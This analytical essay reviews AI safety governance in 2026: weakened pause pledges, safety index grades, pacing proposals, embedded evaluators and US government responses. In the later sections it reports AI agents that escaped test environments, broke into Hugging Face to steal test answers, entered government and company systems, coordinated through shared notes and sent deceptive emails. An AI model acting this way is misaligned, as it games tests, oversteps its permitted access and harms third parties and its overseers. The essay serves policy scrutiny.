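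The example also assumes that the danger comes from whoever wins, which may be true of a system that escapes human control but is less true of misuse. A criminal who wants help with a pathogen needs only one model that will give it. If a careless rival already sells one, a pause by Anthropic does little good. If Anthropic's model is the first with a dangerous ability, a pause keeps that ability from everyone until a rival catches up. The new policy promises a delay in that case only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will catch up soon, and such evidence will be rare when the leading companies are a few months apart. (Its existing safeguards against biological misuse apply whatever its rivals do, so the gap concerns the stronger safeguards that later models may need.)

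Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". The old exception would have covered that situation anyway, so competition alone does not explain why the company dropped its promise. Williams and Freund offer a better explanation. A company that must stop when its model crosses a threshold has a strong incentive to decide that the model hasn't crossed it. Relying on the exception would have given Anthropic a similar incentive to argue that it was adding only a little to the danger.

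A promise to stop at a threshold means less when nobody can tell whether a model has reached it, as Anthropic's experience with biology tests suggests. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

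The argument about security is weaker. Anthropic cited a finding by the research institute RAND that SL5, RAND's highest security standard, is "currently not possible". But the standard that Anthropic moved to its recommendations is roughly SL4, one level down. SL5 was relevant because Anthropic had warned in its old policy that the most advanced models might need stricter security, but the impossibility of SL5 doesn't explain why the company stopped promising SL4.

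Williams and Freund thought in March that Anthropic was not lobbying hard enough for rules that would make every company stop, given its own argument that no company could realistically stop alone. However, they came to view the update more favourably than they had at first, because they preferred an honest statement of limits to a promise that the company would not keep. They still worried that other companies would copy the weaker promise but not the new reports.

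### The AI Safety Index and the "moving goalpost"

By July, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had, like Anthropic, weakened or cancelled pledges to pause on their own as their models approached danger thresholds, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Some of the four had made their pledges depend on what competitors did. The institute's reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and said it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The finding does not establish that the other three were copying Anthropic.

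A promise to pause also requires someone with the authority to order a pause. The institute reported that OpenAI's leaders could override the company's Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it could not tell which internal body, if any, could stop a release against the executives' wishes. It urged OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds measurable. Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, said in a comment on the Future of Life Institute's website that companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That overstates the change at Anthropic, which stopped promising to hold back in every case but did not announce that it would release unsafe models.

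The index is the best-known attempt to turn complaints about AI companies into grades. The institute published the first edition in late 2024, covering six companies, and brought out two more in July and December 2025. The fourth covers nine companies and 37 indicators, using evidence available up to 3 June 2026. The indicators fall into six domains:

- risk assessment, including tests by outsiders before release
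- current harms, which now include a company's record on serious incidents and military work
- safety frameworks
- existential safety, meaning plans for systems that match or exceed human abilities
- governance and accountability, including protection for whistleblowers
- information sharing

Institute staff collected public documents and sent each company a questionnaire. Five companies answered: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew about, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

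Each letter grade requires a minimum average score, such as 2.0 for a C, 2.3 for a C+ and 2.7 for a B-. If the institute used the same minimums in Winter 2025, each company's letter grade from that edition gives the range its average fell in.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Summer score | Least change that fits the letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | None |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Down 0.02 |
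| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | None |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Up 0.03 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | Down 0.12 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | None |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | Down 0.35 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | Down 0.53 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | Not applicable |

OpenAI's lower grade is very weak evidence that its safety work got worse. If one of five reviewers grading a domain gives OpenAI a C instead of a C+, the domain average falls by 0.06 and the overall score by 0.01. Two such decisions could have been enough to remove the plus from OpenAI's overall grade. The institute had also added two indicators and a new panel member since December. The falls at xAI and DeepSeek are too large to explain in this way. A company's score can also change while its letter grade stays the same, since Anthropic's C+ in December could have meant any score from 2.30 to 2.69.

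The lowest grades were for existential safety. The institute states in its summary that no company exceeds a C-, but its table shows a highest grade of D+, shared by Anthropic and OpenAI. Google DeepMind got a D and the other six failed. The reviewers doubted the companies' favoured methods, such as reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, because "detection is not prevention".

The institute, which campaigns for limits on AI development, chose both the indicators and the judges. It says it picked experts without conflicts of interest. But one of them, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which had sided with Elon Musk in court against OpenAI. Another, David Krueger, initiated the 2023 statement on extinction risk. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't check whether the advocates on the panel graded more harshly than the others.

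Companies gain marks on one indicator for endorsing the institute's own October 2025 statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and on another for answering the institute's questionnaire. A company can reasonably object to losing marks for disagreeing with the institute on policy. But the effect is probably small, since the endorsement would count for one sixtieth of the overall score if reviewers weighted the ten indicators in that domain equally.

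Secrecy distorts the grades more, because the institute can't tell whether a company is doing little or just disclosing little, and it has to assume that official reports are true. The index also has limited coverage of the harms that rights groups worry about. It measures current harms largely through standard tests of model behaviour, and one reviewer called the result "not a fully representative assessment of current harm".

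The index serves as a campaign tool by giving journalists a ranking and each company a list of changes that would improve its grade. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a fuller safety framework. But the institute itself notes that five companies updated their frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, so its influence is hard to separate from that of new laws. The finding about pause pledges is more useful than any of the grades because anyone can check it by comparing a company's old policy with its new one, without trusting the panel.

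### Two more resignations

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded that he personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he considered current models low-risk. Both thought the stakes were extremely high, but they disagreed about whether a company that believes this can responsibly keep building AI.

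David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Robinson's criticism carries particular weight because outsiders rely on those reports to judge whether OpenAI has tested a model properly. But outsiders cannot test whether a culture is "broken" in the way they could test a claim that OpenAI had left a particular result out of a report.

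OpenAI's reply that it slows down when necessary is easier to check. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed the training of its most powerful models in September after one of them got around security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet. This supports OpenAI's statement, although the company slowed down only after its controls had failed.

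### From "we cannot stop alone" to "let us all slow down"

By June, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. Two hunger strikers had asked Hassabis for a similar promise in 2025. The Future of Life Institute objected that the companies had attached heavy conditions. Well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, would all have to stop at the same time, on terms they could verify. Nobody had defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

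Pressure from inside the companies grew in July, when staff used *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatories, to ask the US government to support work on ways to slow automated AI development. On 12 September Amodei also called for a slower pace. According to *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (Parekh, 2026), the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI developers depend on, had spoken against a slowdown two days earlier.

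Amodei asked companies to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and the White House accord that company leaders signed later that month recommended similar steps. He also wanted democratic governments and industry to manage the pace of development together, and the United States to seek agreement with China on safety while keeping its limits on chip exports. He thought that even "an extra year or two" before the most dangerous capabilities arrived could greatly reduce the risk (quoted in Gould and Bostock, 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*).

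Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, turned the appeal into an outline for legislation with five elements:

- **Risk assessments:** Developers would assess each new frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing:** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models.
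- **Embedded evaluators:** Every frontier developer would have to admit independent evaluators and give them roughly an employee's access.
- **A speed limit:** A developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to help build the next one.
- **Pacing:** The government could block the training or release of a model whose capabilities had outrun its safeguards.

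The speed limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system designs its successor without human involvement or understanding. Amodei thinks AI may soon be capable of this. He wants any federal law to let states set stricter rules in most areas, which puts him on the campaigners' side in the dispute over preemption.

These proposals answer part of the institute's criticism, because a government agency would decide when to block a model and every American developer would face the same rule. They also address the problem Anthropic described in February, since a company that waits 60 days loses little ground if its American rivals have to wait too. Amodei did not say how far a model's capabilities would have to get ahead of its safeguards before the government could step in.

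He rejected a complete halt, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that AI would bring great benefits, that developers could build it safely, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, disagreed in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the United States should pause first and then try hard to negotiate an international agreement.

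Much of the disagreement is about how soon researchers could learn to control a superintelligent system. The United States might be able to slow down for a year or two and keep its lead, but no lead is long enough to cover a decade, so a slowdown that long would depend on China's agreement. On the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published one proposing shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence.

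### A six-week delay and its likely effect

Amodei also announced that Anthropic, without waiting for a law, had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that no particular incident had prompted the delay. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that Amodei said he could extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

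*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance its models' capabilities to projects that included alignment. The company paused general releases of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it to improve future ones.

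The staff transfer provides one of the few public figures on how an AI company divides its people between capabilities and safety. Anthropic did not publish the size of the teams before and after, so it is unclear whether the 100 people were a large or small share of its capabilities researchers.

Lifland's group modelled the effect of these measures and forecast that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic postponed one training run but did not stop its research. Staff can spend the six weeks improving their methods, and the run will benefit when it starts.

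A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies again to each new model. The table gives the median delays Lifland forecast and, for superintelligence, the results Gould and Bostock got using the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model.

| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
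| 60-day wait | About 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

Gould and Bostock explain why the waits don't add more time. While a company waits to use its newest model, its researchers keep using the previous one, which is only slightly worse. Even the 60-day rule would therefore add only about a third of a year, far short of the one or two years Amodei hoped for in September.

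The figures are uncertain. Lifland describes wide ranges around his medians, and he generously assumed that the 60-to-90-day rule would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. The agreement between the two analyses adds little confidence because both depend on the same group's view of how AI research will speed up. More important, the forecasts measure time rather than safety. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay will have been worthwhile even if it does not postpone AI progress.

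Other critics said the offer was too small. Häggström had earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he thought Amodei was proposing to slow down to 85. If a critical level of capability were six generations of models away, he reasoned, six 14-day waits would add only 84 days, even if all research stopped during each wait.

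*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes slowing AI development by capping the share of computing power that companies use for research to make models more capable. Companies would disclose how they use their computing power, and independent auditors would check the figures. In the paper's example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for such research and 4% for other research, including safety. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period of runaway progress in AI, by a year. Even without a cap, the disclosures would help outsiders check promises like OpenAI's 20% pledge.

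Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic's shares, listed on 19 November, rose on news of the delay, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). *AI* (Parekh, 2026), which cites Reuters, put the rise at about 8% in early trading. Investors may have liked something else in Amodei's essay, or judged that six weeks would do no harm.

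Even so, the episode weakens Anthropic's argument in February that it could not commit to stopping alone. It has since stopped one training run alone, with no visible penalty so far. A short, self-imposed delay is much easier to bear than an open-ended pause, and judging by Lifland's forecast, this one barely slowed Anthropic's progress. But Anthropic could have promised in its policy to make such short delays whatever its rivals did, and it had not. The announcement also came twelve days after a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", so concern for its reputation may have played a part.

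### Assessors inside the companies

The proposal for embedded evaluators advanced faster than any other part of Amodei's September plan. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff members access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners who work full-time inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

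OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each group works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask the groups to delay publication.

This is a clear improvement on the testing of 2024 and 2025, when evaluators often had only a few days with a model and could see little beyond its answers. As recently as June 2026, OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve what METR published about GPT-5.6 Sol. An assessor who works inside a company can also see how the company uses models before releasing them, which matters more as developers rely on unreleased models for their own research.

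The comparison with bank examiners makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is. Bank examiners work for a public authority with legal power over the bank. METR's staff are there at Anthropic's invitation, and their job is to assess and report, so the company could still release a model they had criticised. An evaluator that needs continued access may also hesitate to publish something damaging. Anthropic recognises this danger in its policy on reviewers of its Risk Reports, whose income and reputation should not depend entirely on companies like Anthropic. The agreed scope at OpenAI is a further limit, because an assessor who may examine only certain subjects can miss a problem elsewhere. Lifland, who thinks Amodei's plan is a step in the right direction but doesn't go far enough, supports making embedded evaluators compulsory. A law could give them a right to stay after an unwelcome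 report.

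## June to October 2026: AI agents break into outside systems and governments respond

Researchers at Transluce, which later became one of OpenAI's assessors, discovered that OpenAI's agents had accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission in mid-2026. An agent is an AI system that works through a long task on a computer and chooses its own steps. Görgen (2026) reports in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that OpenAI had not noticed the intrusions and confirmed them only in September. By October, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all entered real systems that their developers had not meant them to touch.

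Critics could now name organisations that AI models had broken into. Before this, they had relied on late reports, short tests and rewritten policies, which can show that a company took more risk but not that anything went wrong.

### Break-ins, mostly during tests

The best-known attack was on Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI announced that two of its own models were responsible. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) identifies them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model. The models had escaped from a controlled test environment to steal the answers to the test they were taking, and performed "tens of thousands of automated actions", Fortune (2026) reported. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called it the first publicly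 known attack of its kind that an autonomous AI system had designed and carried out.

Campaigners on catastrophic risk have long argued that an AI system can do harm without being malicious, because it may take steps its makers never wanted in pursuit of an ordinary goal such as a high score. The episode fits that argument, since the models were trying to cheat on a test. The setting weakens the evidence a little, because OpenAI was testing the models on security tasks, and a model working on those is more likely to attack something than one that is booking a flight.

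At a conference in August, OpenAI's researchers traced the attack back to early May. Agents struggling with their tasks had begun leaving notes for one another, which grew into a message board for dividing up the work, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. OpenAI therefore had about two months in which closer monitoring might have caught the problem.

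On 29 September the New York Times reported that, months before the attack, OpenAI staff had asked managers to monitor new models more closely during testing, warning that existing oversight was inadequate. According to Görgen's summary, they were told that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. This is some of the most direct evidence for the complaint that companies put speed ahead of safety, because it links a decision to hurry to a particular failure. It doesn't prove that better monitoring would have stopped the models.

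| Developer | What the models entered | How it became known |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Australia's Medicare portal, in June | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed it in September |
| OpenAI | US Commerce Department and SEC websites, in mid-2026 | Transluce found it, and OpenAI confirmed it in September |
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, in July | Hugging Face disclosed it, then OpenAI |
| Anthropic | Outside systems, in four cases | Anthropic disclosed them between 30 July and 9 September |
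| Meta | An unnamed company's systems | Meta disclosed it in early August |
| Google | Three companies' systems | Google confirmed it in September |

The details of Google's case come from The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). OpenAI admitted another intrusion in September, weeks after announcing new safeguards.

In Meta's case, Irregular, an outside firm involved in the evaluation, misconfigured the test and accidentally gave the Muse Spark 1.1 model internet access. The firm stressed that the model had not broken out of a closed environment. Anthropic also found a misconfiguration. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it explained that it had told its models they were in a simulation, but it still judged their behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were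 real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. A company can correct a network setting quickly, but recklessness is a trait of the model and may persist when customers use it.

Government testers had similar trouble. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its tests in July, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. These included creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards, and according to Nolan its researchers still don't fully understand why the models acted against real targets. Campaigners usually ask for government testers to get more model access, but these testers also needed better ways to contain the models.

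The number of break-ins is a poor measure of how careless a company is. Many happened because developers were testing how well their models could hack, which safety campaigners want them to do. A developer that skipped those tests might have had nothing to disclose, but its customers would have been no safer.

OpenAI's handling of the Australian case is harder to defend. The company learned of the break-in in August but told the Australian government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox. Days later, it left the case off a list of incidents published with its reporting protocol. It was also slow to release details of the Hugging Face attack. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to share them for others to study and to provide $100 million of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake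 of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers, in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026).

Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* says a letter that followed the attack went part of the way towards putting frontier companies and pause campaigners on the same side. The blog mainly credits two groups, Encode and Guidelight AI Standards.

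### Washington holds back two models

The US government had begun to restrict AI models before the public knew about any of these break-ins. Officials were worried about hacking because Anthropic's Mythos had proved very good at finding flaws in software. In May they drafted an order that asked developers for 90 days' access to their strongest models before release. President Trump postponed the signing over concerns that such a policy could weaken America's technological lead, Newsday reported. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, was among those who had pushed back, according to PPC Land. The version Trump signed on 2 June cut the 90 days to a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

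The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. A developer may then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and may work with officials to choose those partners. All of this is voluntary, and Trump ruled out using the order to create a mandatory licence.

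PPC Land argued that the order revived the logic of the Biden order that Trump had revoked 17 months earlier, since both were meant to let the government see powerful models before the public did. The purposes are similar, but Biden's order required companies to report on their tests, while Trump's order made cooperation voluntary and asked for the model itself, from which officials can learn more than from a report. Trump's order also defined covered frontier models more narrowly, excluding a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking.

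Anthony Aguirre, chief executive of the Future of Life Institute, called the order "an important step in the right direction". He also wanted the government to have the power to block a release that posed an unacceptable risk to national security, according to CGTN (2026).

Ten days later, on 12 June, the administration did something close to that without a new law. The Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States". Anthropic switched both off for all customers to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic said officials were worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for some hacking-related tasks. It called the problem narrow and said the government had given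 it no detailed written support for its position. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known use of export controls of this kind.

The Commerce Department allowed a limited return of Mythos 5 on 27 June and lifted the controls three days later, according to MeriTalk. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days, with extra guardrails that Anthropic had agreed on with the government. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result "a fragile truce".

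The directive is the strongest single piece of evidence against the claim that the US government always puts speed first. It took a leading American product off the market for almost three weeks over a suspected weakness in the product's safeguards. But it was an odd safety measure, since it did not cover Americans, and an American criminal who got round the safeguards would be as dangerous as a foreign one. Americans lost access only because Anthropic chose to switch the models off for everyone.

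On 26 June, OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners and delayed a wider release, explaining on its website that the government had requested this. It described them as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) reported that officials had approved each one individually, which would mean OpenAI had let the government decide who got access. OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default", Fortune (2026) reported.

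Within a month of this careful launch, Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Partner lists and export controls limit who can use a finished product, so they can't prevent an accident while the developer is testing a model or using one it has not released.

### The framework the public could not read

On 4 August, two months after the June order, officials presented their voluntary framework for examining models to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. The companies at the meeting agreed to it. The administration said it did not plan to publish the framework, and outsiders know its contents only from leaks. Nolan reports that it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that present a national security risk, and that a source familiar with the briefing said nobody had clearly defined either condition.

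Under the reported terms, developers would submit a model when it was nearly ready for launch, and officials from several agencies would review it for up to 30 days. The model would be kept in a high-security environment that logged access in detail, and the developer's own staff would have only limited use of it. That limit would partly control the internal use of unreleased models, but only after submission. Under these terms, the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have done so before their developer had submitted anything.

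The framework apparently leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download. Companies that are trying to catch up could benefit from facing fewer obstacles, or they could lose customers, who may prefer a model that the government has examined. The exclusion also covers open models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the Chinese developers that worry Washington most. An American review could do little about those models anyway, since their developers have no reason to submit them.

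Groups that rarely agree objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, wrote, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally opposes such rules, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted the work done at a civilian agency, where people could see and question it.

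Officials have fair reasons to keep the hacking tests secret, because a developer could train a model to do well on a published test and a hostile state could learn what the government is looking for. Those reasons don't apply to the definition of a covered model, the length of the review or what happens when a model does badly. Without that information, the public cannot tell whether the government is examining the most dangerous models or whether small companies are at a disadvantage.

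### The accord of 29 September

Trump met technology executives for lunch at the White House on 29 September, after two weeks of news about OpenAI's agents. The meeting produced a voluntary accord, formally titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump signed it with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended the lunch but is not among the signatories.

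Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four steps for companies that train and release frontier models:

1. The company monitors each model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
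3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them.

Had OpenAI followed these steps in June, it might have noticed the Medicare break-in sooner. But the news would have gone to a committee of OpenAI's own directors. No public authority receives reports under the accord, as Görgen points out, so Australia would still have depended on OpenAI to tell it. Companies check their accounts through a similar structure of internal auditors, an outside firm and a board committee, but the law also makes listed companies publish audited results, and regulators can punish them for false ones.

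The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of unspecified "consequences" for companies that break it. Trump also suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", but he did not set out its powers.

The signatories wrote that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations," as quoted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). That is weaker than the Biden administration's position in 2023 that new laws would be necessary. The four steps also call only for reports inside the company, whereas the 2023 commitments included public ones. But the new accord is more specific about who inside a company has to check the work.

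The accord's makers disagreed about its purpose. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called it a start. Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) interpreted this as a claim that the job was done.

On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official documents (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The new term has the same legal meaning as the old one for now, though Trump's science adviser has 60 days to propose another. The order contains nothing about risk. It will make the public debate harder to follow, because campaigners use "superintelligence" for future systems far more capable than people, while the government will use almost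 the same word for tools such as a chatbot that helps with passport forms.

### Can the companies police themselves?

Trump argued that models are so complex that outsiders would find them very hard to inspect. He said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA can catch people who misuse AI. He described AI as a race with China with no second place, and promised never to "stifle the growth" of a technology he expects to be bigger than the industrial revolution. Huang added a commercial argument, that safety is how companies earn trust.

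This argument has some merit. Few people outside the companies understand frontier models as well as those who build them, and a business customer won't want an agent that might break into a supplier's network. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, also argued that companies need freedom to innovate in safety as well as in capabilities. The day before the meeting, OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Sam Altman said that pacing OpenAI's progress sometimes meant not training a model at all.

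Prosecution is a weak substitute for oversight in these cases because criminal law mostly punishes people who intend harm. In June, Trump ordered prosecutors to prioritize cases against anyone who uses AI to get into a computer illegally, but nobody at OpenAI had told the models to attack Hugging Face.

Johnson opposed legislation, arguing that progress in AI had made the proposals of an earlier House task force obsolete. That is a good reason to avoid writing a detailed technical test into a statute, but not to reject a duty to tell victims promptly, which new models would not make obsolete.

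Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that developers in the AI race make unsafe decisions that harm the American public. He said that only robust liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the harm. The accord leaves the incentives he describes mostly unchanged. It also gives companies no way to verify that their competitors are being cautious, because each audit report goes only to the audited company's board.

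Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, doubted that anyone should put "so much faith in self-policing" when the consequences of such incidents will grow as models improve. Wheeler also stressed in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that AI companies need to consider the public interest in their decisions. The objection applies most strongly to OpenAI, whose staff had reportedly seen the danger but been overruled because of the release schedule. An internal team can check controls, as the accord recommends, but managers still need to act on what it finds.

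Since July, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been meeting to plan their own rule-making body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hoped to launch by early 2027. Among other things, it would decide how companies report incidents. Görgen objects that the companies had concealed their own incidents and that most of the world had no part in the discussions. The charge of concealment applies much more to OpenAI's handling of the Australian case than to Anthropic, which published its four cases itself.

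### Bills in Congress

The day before the accord was signed, Amodei took suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks to John Thune, the Senate majority leader. On the day of the signing, one senator's objection stopped a bill that would have made safety reviews mandatory. The bill's supporters had asked the Senate to pass it without the usual debate and vote, a request that any one senator can block. The objection therefore shows how hard it is to pass a safety law quickly, but not how many senators wanted one.

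Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter bill in September, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the ban would cover systems people already use. This is a serious drafting problem, because a definition wide enough to stop a dangerous system early is likely to cover some harmless ones. The bill has not become law. Its proposed pause goes well beyond the testing and disclosure that most earlier bills required.

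### Safety or national security?

Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a real change in the June order and in a memorandum on the military and intelligence use of AI that Trump issued four days later. The memorandum told agencies to adopt AI faster but also to test it rigorously, and it banned the use of AI for unauthorised or unlawful surveillance of Americans. According to Klare, the administration rethought its hands-off approach because of rogue behaviour by advanced models, the hacking ability of Mythos and a dispute with Anthropic.

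In that dispute, Anthropic had asked the Pentagon not to use its Claude models to control autonomous weapons or carry out mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that only the Pentagon could set such rules and declared the company a "supply chain risk". The June memorandum lets the government end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly depart from its policy. So the administration was willing to accept some limits on AI as long as it set them. A ban on surveillance that is already unlawful is also less than Anthropic had asked for.

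National security explains these measures better than a general return to safety does. Safety regained some priority in Washington where it coincided with national security, but hardly any on other issues. The NSA decides which models are risky enough to examine, the test measures hacking, and the order against Fable 5 was aimed at foreigners. None of this addresses discrimination or harm to children. Campaigners on catastrophic risk still gained something, because a model that can break into a hospital's computers is dangerous whether officials call it a safety problem or a security problem. The accord overlaps with their concerns even more, since it also covers biological and chemical risks and the alignment of models.

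The security approach also gives officials a great deal of discretion. Anthropic was in conflict with the Pentagon when the Commerce Department acted against its models. The two disputes may have been unrelated, but without published criteria, outsiders cannot rule out a connection. A law specifying which test a model must pass would protect developers from government retaliation as well as protecting the public from unsafe models.

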